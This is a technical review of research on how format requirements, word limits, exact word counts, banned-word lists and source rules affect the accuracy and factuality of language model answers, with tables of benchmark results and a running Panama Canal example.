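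In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They asked ten models to answer in free text, in a format that was requested but not enforced, and in the same format enforced by restricted decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the questions covered competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in free text and the average change in points, with thinking mode off.

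| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
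| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. On average, they scored 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. The request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of answers in a valid format from 56% to 92% without improving accuracy, so failures to produce the format don't explain the loss.

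GPT-5.4 nano is an exception. Enforcing JSON did not hurt its performance, but enforcing the other formats caused large losses, including 59 points on maths in XML. It often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it for enforced JSON only.

Their data also show how much a measure like SustainScore can exaggerate the harm from requesting a format. When the prompt requested one, about 24% of the open models' correct answers became wrong, for a SustainScore of 76%. Total accuracy fell by only four percentage points because many wrong answers became right. Answers often changed by chance in this study because the models sampled their tokens at random and two of the three test sets were multiple-choice.

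A likely cause of the real loss in accuracy is that the format changes how much reasoning the model writes. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median difference across all cases was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format greatly shortened or lengthened the response, and least likely when the length stayed about the same.

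### Solving first and formatting second

If models do worse because they reason and format at the same time, they should do better when they finish reasoning first. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways with the six open models.

In the two-pass method, the model first answers in free text, then converts that answer to the required format in a second request. Compared with asking for the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. The method requires a second request and roughly twice as many tokens.

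On the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after the second pass than they had in free text, so not all of the gain came from recovering lost points. The second pass may also have corrected mistakes or made the final answer easier for the grading program to find.

Thinking mode separates reasoning from formatting within a single request, because the model reasons before it starts the formatted answer. It significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations, with an average gain of 9.2 points, and worsened 11, most of them logic puzzles. The models' reasoning was similar in length whether or not they had to format the answer afterwards, and less than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting.

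For writing, only the two-pass method helped. Five models' quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points when they wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and thinking mode did not close the gap. With two passes and no thinking, the loss shrank to 0.5 points for one model and between 1.5 and 7 for the other four. To check whether the markup had affected the language model that judged quality, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the same model judge the plain text. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the writing itself had got worse.

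### The size of the format

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested whether the harm to reasoning depends on how much the format requires. Four models solved 100 hard competition problems in free text and in four versions of JSON. The smallest version had only a field for the answer. The next added one field for reasoning, and the third had a list of steps. The full version took 1,774 characters to describe and required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list likely mistakes, verify each step and describe another way to solve it.

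| Requested form | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 92% | 86% | 56% | 59% |
| Answer only | 92% | 90% | 17% | 54% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 96% | 90% | 59% | 58% |
| List of steps, then answer | 94% | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| Full version | 93% | 55% | 42% | 36% |

None of the four models lost more than a point when they answered in JSON with one reasoning field before the answer. GPT-4o's score fell sharply when the format left it no space to reason, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same problem when it put the answer first. When an even stricter format forced GPT-4o mini to reply only with the inputs for another program, it solved 10% of the problems.

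The full JSON version requires extra content as well as syntax, so Fan also asked for nearly the same content in ordinary prose. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% in free text, 81% with the detailed prose request and 53% with the full JSON. GPT-4o mini scored 62%, 54% and 34%. The extra content therefore lowered each model's score by 8 or 9 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

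For Haiku, most of the second loss came from a token limit. The experiment allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84%, less than five points below its free-text score. GPT-4o mini had not run out of tokens, and the larger limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Its loss is therefore better evidence than Haiku's that a format can interfere with reasoning.

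Postponing the format helped here too. When prompted to solve the problem in plain language and then write the JSON in the same response, Haiku rose from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o mini from 37% to 57%, both close to their free-text scores.

### Spare capacity

Fan's explanation is that a strong model has spare capacity for the format, while a weaker one must take it from its reasoning. A model's accuracy on other difficult tests only moderately predicted how much accuracy it lost (a rank correlation of 0.50 across 16 combinations of model and test).

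Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't fit a simple version of this idea, because they were almost equally accurate in free text. On the problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, from which Fan infers that Sonnet had more spare capacity. But Haiku's longer answers also give a simpler reason for it to run into the token limit. "Capacity" could come to mean whatever the stronger model turns out to have, and critics make the same kind of complaint about cognitive load theory.

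Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the full JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, although its scores in the other conditions remained stable. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's system and keeps the original figure. But because the scores fell only in the most demanding format, it is hard to tell whether the system change or the format itself lowered them.

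Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 harder tests to see whether the strongest models also lose accuracy when answering in JSON. On 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, its score fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. Ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). On 198 science questions, its score fell by four points, which was also not statistically significant. Combining the two tests gives p = 0.02, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. On 500 still harder maths problems, the model did equally well in both formats. With thinking mode on, the gap on the AIME problems narrowed to 2.3 points.

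### A search for causal effects

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o with more closely matched prompts. Both the free-text and formatted prompts asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the researchers repeated each comparison with several wordings of the instructions. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

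The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of eight test sets and three formats, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect, and about one would be expected to by chance. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML, another data format, raised accuracy at joining letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

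A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there was no effect. On one set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even this difference was not significant. GPT-4o also scored about 95% on some of the sets, which leaves little room to detect a benefit and suggests that the problems were too easy to challenge the model.

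Still, the result agrees with Fan's. Yuan and colleagues used only two fields, with reasoning first, and GPT-4o lost no accuracy with the same arrangement in Fan's test. It lost accuracy in that test when the format left out the reasoning or required many extra fields. Yuan and colleagues also found that the reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

### Which models still lose accuracy

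Accuracy drops most clearly in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters when they answer without thinking first. Asking for a simple format lowered their accuracy by between 1 and 7 points on average. Older small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano also lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues did not test larger open models.

Asking for a simple format did not lower the average scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's main experiment, but this does not contradict the result, because Fan used a much longer list of fields and a token limit one quarter as large. Users of recent commercial models can therefore ask for JSON without much risk if the reasoning comes before the answer and the model has enough tokens to finish. Claude Opus 4.7 may lose a few points on problems near the limit of its ability, but the evidence is weak.

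Opus 4.7 is the newest model in any of these comparisons. Developers have since released stronger models, and thinking mode, which removed most of the loss on reasoning tasks, is now common. Both changes make a simple format less likely to cause large losses, though nobody appears to have published this comparison for models released in late 2026.

Strong models can still fail to produce the exact format requested. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on long office and programming jobs. The hardest parts were points where the model had to stop and verify something, such as an exact output format, the source of a fact or a scheduling rule, rather than ordinary reasoning questions. The test did not include the same jobs without the format rules, so it measures how well the models followed those rules but not whether the rules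 interfered with their reasoning.

Format can also change a model's answer to a question with no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to open requests, such as "Name a tree", in prose and in a data format. Answers were slightly more predictable in the data format, where average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, was 1.58 bits, compared with 1.80 in prose. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually, and all six moved towards the most common answers. The models that had given the most unusual answers in prose changed the most.

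## Word limits and factual accuracy

In Fan's tests, GPT-4o solved far fewer problems when the JSON format left it no space to reason. A word limit directly restricts that space and also affects which facts the model includes. Researchers have found both more and fewer errors in short answers, mostly because they asked different kinds of questions.

### How a length rule can cause an error

A short word limit can leave no room to correct a false premise. Suppose the user asks for one short sentence on why the canal made San Francisco grow. "It shortened the sea route to the East Coast" is nine words long but leaves the premise uncorrected. An accurate reply has to add that the city had been growing for decades before the canal opened, which roughly triples the length. In the 150-word rewrite, including this qualification leaves less room for other facts.

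A tight word limit can also leave no room for intermediate reasoning. If the draft says that the canal turned 100 in 2004, correcting the opening year to 1914 means also changing 2004 to 2014. One such change is easy, but with ten linked dates a model would do better to list them and check each one, and a short direct answer has no room for that. In thinking mode, the model can do this before the visible answer, so a limit on the answer should matter less.

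A high minimum word count creates a different risk of error. If the user wants the 600-word draft expanded to 1,500 words, the model has to add 900 words of new material, such as engineers' names, excavation volumes and death tolls. Once it has used the well-known facts, it has to add lesser-known ones, which it is less likely to get right.

### Short answers to questions with a false premise

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested how asking a model for short answers affects its resistance to misinformation. They collected stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts, then wrote questions in English, French and Spanish that treated the stories as true. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. In their example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential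 agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

Each of 17 models answered about 876 prompts. Roughly half had neutral instructions or none, and the others asked for a concise, brief or few-word answer. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer presented the false story as fact. Asking for brevity significantly lowered resistance to the false story in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percentage points. In the first results from Giskard, the company behind Phare, resistance fell from 84% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74% to 63% for GPT-4o.

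| Effect of asking for a short answer | Models |
|---|---|
| Significantly lower resistance | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
| No significant change | DeepSeek V3 (earlier version), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

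With about 440 answers in each group, the test could miss a drop of five points, so brevity may also have reduced the accuracy of some models in the second row.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's account of the results, attributes the errors to a lack of space, since a good rebuttal has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right information. But the judges were also told to accept an answer that only denied the event or said the model hadn't heard of it, and "No such plan exists" takes four words. Lack of space therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model asked for a few words may treat the request as a demand for just a name or date, and supply one. If so, adding "tell me if the question is mistaken" might prevent many of the errors, but Giskard did not report testing such an instruction.

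Models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, which could have made the concise ones look worse than they were. To check, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 judgments of answers to prompts that asked for conciseness and 50 of answers to prompts that didn't. They found three errors in each group. A sample this small could miss a difference of up to about nine points, so judge bias might account for some of the smaller drops, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points.

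The original study left out reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) added them and compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models were little or no better at resisting hallucination (presenting false information as fact). Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims users stated openly, but no better at handling leading questions and subtle false premises. The announcement doesn't compare concise with neutral instructions, so we don't know whether asking for brevity still harms accuracy as much in these models or in the stronger ones released since.

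### Problems on which brevity helped

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that brevity can also improve accuracy on a small set of problems. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 questions on arithmetic, science, common sense and reading comprehension, and picked out the 115 that small models answered correctly more often than large ones. Three small and four large models then answered these questions again, once with no limit, once with a word limit (under 50 words for arithmetic and under ten for reading comprehension), and once with only the final answer allowed.

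With the word limit, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. The median length of the large models' answers fell from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much on simple problems. Allowing only the final answer worked less well, which suggests that some written reasoning was useful.

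The table shows the small models' lead over the large ones, in percentage points. A negative figure means the large models did better.

| Type of question | Problems selected | No limit | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| Advanced science (MMLU-STEM) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
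| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The two reversals in the table come from only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim also chose problems that large models often failed and small models usually solved, which favours the result because almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small ones'. SustainScore has the opposite bias, because it includes only problems that the model has just solved. A rise of 26 points is probably too large to come from selection alone, but we can't tell how much selection contributed without a neutral rewording for comparison.

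Hakim also notes that the large models in this experiment were chosen partly because they seemed especially prone to over-elaboration, so the effect is an upper estimate. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were smaller than the study's own threshold for a large model.

The reading questions don't fit the explanation well. Hakim classified about four in five of the large models' failures on these questions as long, faulty reasoning, a higher share than for any other question type. But the word limit did not reduce the gap. Hakim suggests that the extra writing is useful because these questions require a model to combine several sentences.

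The 115 problems are 7.7% of the total. If brevity raised accuracy by 26 points on these and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by two points. Hakim did not test the other 1,370 problems, where a limit could lower accuracy. The result is evidence that brevity sometimes helps. It doesn't contradict Phare, because an arithmetic problem has no false premise to correct.

### Why long answers contain a higher share of errors

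Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on 183 people and 140 other topics, such as a virus. A program split each text into single claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and then checked any that Wikipedia didn't support against Google Search results. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 89% of the time.

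Precision, the share of claims that the sources supported, fell as the texts grew. In biographies it was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other topics it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but longer texts also make more claims. If a biography makes one checkable claim every five words, about one of the 20 claims in a 100-word text would be unsupported, and nine or ten of the 100 claims in a 500-word text.

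Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline:

- **Earlier mistakes.** A false statement might lead the model into further ones. The researchers changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2% after the altered sentence and 90.8% after the original.
- **More text to take into account.** The researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths, then write 200 words about the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5%, whether the first section had 100 words or 400.
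- **Running out of reliable facts.** The researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided between two topics, balancing the topics across the two conditions. Dividing the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

The third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, therefore has the best support, but they inferred it from one model's output and did not directly measure what the model knew. One of their examples also fits it poorly. In a 100-word biography of an Indian judge, GPT-4o wrote that he served as a chief justice from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it gave the year of his appointment as 2009. The model had not run out of facts, because it had given a different date for the same event in the shorter text.

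Newer models make fewer errors of this kind. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-5's thinking version appears to have error rates between 1.1% and 3.7% on three sets of long-form questions without web browsing. The chart doesn't compare answers of different lengths, so the model's precision may still fall as its answers get longer, though from a higher starting point.

### Two errors in 20 claims, or one in five

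Whether a short answer counts as more accurate depends on the measure. Compare two versions of the Panama text:

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong claims | 2 | 1 |
| Correct claims | 18 | 4 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |

The long version has higher precision but twice as many errors. A newsletter editor who has to print a correction for every mistake might prefer the short version, while a student who wants to learn about the canal would probably prefer the long one.

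A longer text is more likely to contain an error, even when the same share of its claims is correct. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a text with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, while a text with 20 claims has a 36% chance.

Precision also ignores omissions. A text that said only that the Panama Canal is in Panama would have perfect precision, and leaving out the draft's wrong opening year would raise precision. If the long version gave nine of the ten facts the user needed and the short version gave four, their coverage would be 90% and 40%. Zhao and colleagues recommend measures that count coverage as well as precision.

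Some scoring methods penalize long answers even when they are correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. If the reference answer is "1914" and the model writes "The Panama Canal opened to ships in the year 1914", only one of its ten words matches, so the answer scores 0.18 and counts as a hallucination. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, simple measures of answer length detected hallucinations about as well as some sophisticated methods. This doesn't mean that a word limit would prevent hallucinations, because a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer.

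### Concise answers that looked more faithful

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and the model answers from the results. Developers often measure faithfulness, the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support. A faithful answer can still be false if the documents are wrong.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested how length affects this measure. They kept the retrieved documents the same for 50 questions and changed only the length instruction. GPT-5.1 judged every answer.

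| Instruction | Average length | Faithfulness | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 tokens | 82% | 71% |
| No length instruction | 62 tokens | 86% | 79% |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 tokens | 64% | 82% |

Before adjustment for length, the short answers scored 18 points higher than the detailed ones. Levy and colleagues then fitted a line relating faithfulness to the logarithm of the answer's length and compared how far each group lay above or below it. After this adjustment, the detailed answers were 11 points ahead. The researchers conclude that short answers looked better only because they contained fewer claims to check.

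This conclusion goes too far, because the adjusted figures don't establish that detailed answers are more reliable. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the documents support, so if every claim were equally likely to have support, an answer with 15 claims would score the same on average as one with three. The lower score means that a larger proportion of the claims in the detailed answers were unsupported, much as Zhao and colleagues found with biographies. The instruction also largely determined the length, so adjusting for length removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Among the answers to either of the first two instructions, length had almost no relation to faithfulness (a correlation of −0.06), so it is doubtful that one line fits all three groups. The adjusted figures are still a reason not to treat brevity as proof of better use of the documents.

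Another comparison in the same work suggests that detail need not lower faithfulness. Faithfulness was 77% when the model was told to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the evidence was insufficient, compared with 61% when it was told to write one concise sentence. Levy and colleagues attribute this gap to both wording and length. Asking for a source for each claim is a sensible precaution for someone who wants a longer text.

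### Exact word counts

"Exactly 150 words" is harder to obey than "at most 150 words", partly because models write in tokens, and the number of tokens doesn't determine the number of words. Models also choose each token without a built-in word counter, so they have to work out their position from the text so far and start to finish the last sentence at the right moment. Counting is hard for models even without this complication, as Dai and Fan found with rows of identical items. In thinking mode, a model can number the words of a draft before it answers.

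Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* that the phrasing of the request also matters. They gave models 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows the average success rate of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off.

| Wording (N is the number of words) | Exact count |
|---|---|
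| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The first sentence in the table is a double negative and worked as well as the plain request, so negative wording isn't the only cause. Zhan and colleagues also tried positive requests with nine of the models. "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time. The second request is longer and puts the number at the end, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" is also longer and ends with the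 word count, and it succeeded 48.2% of the time.

With the plain request, the eleven models missed the target by an average of 0.7 words, so most failures were close. Some may also depend on how the grading program counted words. It treated anything between two spaces as a word, including a dash with a space on each side, and it also counted headings and introductory phrases.

The best wording varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain request and fifth with "Use no word count except N". A short, direct request is the safest choice on this evidence, but Zhan and colleagues tested no target above 12 words, so the differences may not hold at 150 words.

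They also didn't check whether the answers were true, and neither did Vasileva, who tested exact counts. Qi and colleagues did measure correctness under a length constraint, but their tests don't distinguish an exact count from a looser limit.

The idea that requiring an exact word count lowers factual accuracy is reasonable but unproven. If a model asked for exactly 150 words has written 147, it might add harmless words such as "very" and "famous", or it might add a detail it is unsure of. If it has written 153, it might delete a qualifier such as "partly" and turn a careful claim into a false one. Researchers could test this by giving models the same drafts with requests for exactly 150, about 150 and at most 150 words, then counting errors and missing facts.

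## Vocabulary and source rules that the truth cannot satisfy

Unlike a word limit, a vocabulary rule restricts which words the model can use, and a source rule restricts which evidence it can use. Either rule can exclude something a true answer needs. A model that still obeys then has to give a vaguer answer or a different one.

### Where the probability goes

With restricted decoding, software can enforce a ban as well as a format. It sets the probability of the banned tokens to zero, then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they still add up to one, which is known as renormalisation. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

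q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A).

Suppose the user bans the word "canal" and the model has written "In 1914, the United States opened the Panama". The table uses invented probabilities for the next word.

| Next word | Before the ban | After the ban | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.95 | 0 | True |
| waterway | 0.02 | 0.40 | True, same meaning |
| route | 0.02 | 0.40 | True, but vaguer |
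| Railway | 0.01 | 0.20 | False (the railway opened in 1855) |

The allowed words together had only 0.05 of the probability, so each becomes 20 times as likely. A false claim that the model would have made in one of 100 answers now appears in one of five. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) finds that enforcement distorts the output most when the allowed tokens had little probability to begin with. A ban can also help. If the user bans "1904", some of its probability moves to "1914". *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that the right answer becomes more likely whenever the software removes only wrong tokens.

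Step-by-step enforcement also ignores what comes later. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits at random, under a rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid strings, 001, 010 and 100, should appear equally often. But the rule allows either 0 or 1 as the first digit, so the model starts with 1 half the time and must then write two 0s. As a result, 100 appears twice as often as either of the other strings. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that, to correct this, the software would have to weight each token by the model's chance of completing a valid text after it.

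The same thing can happen with a name. Once the model has written "the Isthmian", it needs the banned word to complete the commission's real name. It could have written a true description instead, such as "the American commission in charge of the works", but the ban takes effect only after "the Isthmian" is already written.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes software that goes back to the start of a banned phrase and makes it less likely, without always forbidding it. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, but "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. Dividing the first figure by 100 still leaves "Tapestry" about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the model uses the accurate word. A strict ban would have made "Mural" the leading candidate.

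A ban in a prompt changes the probabilities the model computes but leaves every token available, and the model can plan a sentence that doesn't need the banned word. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for such bans, though it is exact for bans enforced by removing tokens.

The effect of a requested ban also depends on which alternatives remain. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed specific words. The listed words almost disappeared, but unlisted sensory words remained about twice as common as in the study participants' messages. For *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025), researchers had a program rewrite the first 200 paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby* without particular letters. Excluding any one of the 16 rarest letters left the text about equally close to the original in meaning, but excluding more common ones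 left it much less close. A ban on one word with good synonyms should therefore do little harm.

### The pull of a banned word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is. Rana calculated the probability that the model would answer with the expected word, and called this semantic pressure. The model then answered each question 16 times after being told not to use that word.

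The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. The 44% rate is much higher than the 2% to 10% that Vasileva found for a forbidden word, probably because Rana tested one small model and banned its most likely answer.

Rana also measured how much the instruction lowered the word's probability. Under high pressure, the probability fell by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a model that says the word must still have given it a high probability. Under low pressure, the model broke the ban in 62 cases, and in these the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Naming a word can therefore make the model more likely to say it, but this happened in only 27% of all failures and 13% of successes.

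An instruction that bans a word also contains it, and the model usually attended more to the banned word than to "Do not". This happened in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it cannot explain why some bans fail. Rana's first version of the paper did not include this comparison, and a reader who saw only the failures could easily have mistaken the pattern for the cause.

The two outcomes diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the final layer's internal state with the one from the run without a ban, the banned word's probability rose by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. This is direct evidence that the ban takes effect there, at least in this model.

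Rana counted any answer without the banned word as a success, even if the model named Lyon as the capital of France. The experiment shows when a model follows a ban on the true answer, but not how often it gives a false answer instead.

### Obedient descriptions that nobody can guess

In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words, and others try to guess it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 194 Italian Taboo cards. The models had to write descriptions of at most 30 words, without the forbidden words or any word with the same root. To measure the descriptions' usefulness, the researchers had both models guess the word and checked whether it was among their ten most likely answers. The table compares descriptions written without and with the ban.

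| Describing model | Obeyed the rules | Gemma's guesses | gpt-oss's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% → 91% | 25% → 11% | 9% → 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34% → 97% | 22% → 17% | 7% → 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 25% → 72% | 18% → 19% | 6% → 4% |

The target words became harder to guess from the descriptions in five of the six comparisons. Some loss is inevitable because the game bans the most helpful words, but the rules still allow good descriptions. When people wrote descriptions with time to think, other people guessed 85% of the target words. They guessed only 23% from descriptions by models that were told to avoid the banned words.

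People did better, at 38%, when software enforced the ban while the model wrote. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes models too cautious, while enforcement pushes them towards more precise paraphrases. Judging by the percentages, each group had only about 60 descriptions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some descriptions were fluent but wrong. With the ban enforced, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of often salty liquid, such as a tear. This looks like the false alternative in the Panama example, but a model of this size may describe the Italian word for semolina incorrectly even without a ban. The researchers did not report how often its descriptions were wrong without one.

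### Banned-word lists in ordinary prose

Most users who ban words want better style, and the banned words are rarely the answer to a question. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this practice. Seven models explained topics such as vaccines and encryption, with and without one of eight bans. One ban covered the word "the", others covered punctuation or lists, and one covered "however", "therefore" and three similar words.

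The models usually complied but wrote much less. GPT-4o mini's average answer shrank from 472 words to 216. When Qwen2.5-7B had to explain vaccines without the word "the", its answer fell from 402 words to 55. The shorter explanation was still broadly correct but left out most of the detail.

GPT-4o listed the factual claims in three small models' unrestricted answers and found only half of them in the restricted answers. That figure exaggerates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also contain different claims. When the researchers banned lists, Mistral 7B wrote slightly more than before, yet only 59% of the original claims reappeared, presumably because it made other claims instead. A second unrestricted answer to each question would have shown how much of the difference was normal variation.

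Ten people with technical training also compared the answers of these three models. They rated the restricted answers 6%, 11% and 22% lower for correctness. Ratings fell more for readability, by 9%, 15% and 32%, and most for comprehensiveness. Raters who see a less complete answer beside a fuller one may mark it down on every scale, and nobody counted false statements. The study therefore gives good evidence that bans make these models leave out facts, but only weak evidence that bans make the models state falsehoods.

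Paech and colleagues found little harm to knowledge when they trained models to avoid 1,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases. On a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 3 12B scored 59% before training and 56% to 59% afterwards. Its arithmetic scores changed by about one point at most, and the scores of Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed on either test. But when software instead blocked the first token of each of the 8,000 phrases, it also blocked many acceptable words, and Gemma's writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

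This result applies only partly to a list of banned words in a prompt. The models had learned to avoid the phrases before the tests, so they had no extra instruction to follow. The phrases also came from fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper", and a model doesn't need them to answer an arithmetic question. Qi and colleagues did count wrong solutions under a vocabulary rule, but their rule required certain words instead of banning them.

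No published test appears to have measured whether an ordinary list of banned words raises the share of false claims in a model's answers. In the Panama prompt, banning "however" probably carries little risk, because "but" means the same. Banning "canal" is riskier, because the word is part of several names and has no exact substitute.

### Journal articles only

Source rules pose the same problem, but the facts about a source can't be reworded to fit the rule. Suppose the user wants only journal articles as sources, but the best evidence for a claim about the canal is a government report. The model can cite the report, which is a violation. It can keep the report's title and author but name a journal as the publisher, which is distortion. It can invent an article, which is fabrication. It could also say that it knows of no suitable journal article.

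Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested which of these a model chooses. Without search tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field that publishes much of its best-known work at conferences. Each model did this twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off (GPT-5.2) or at its minimum (Gemini). Twenty students then searched Google Scholar for each of the 1,000 records, and Niimi checked the results.

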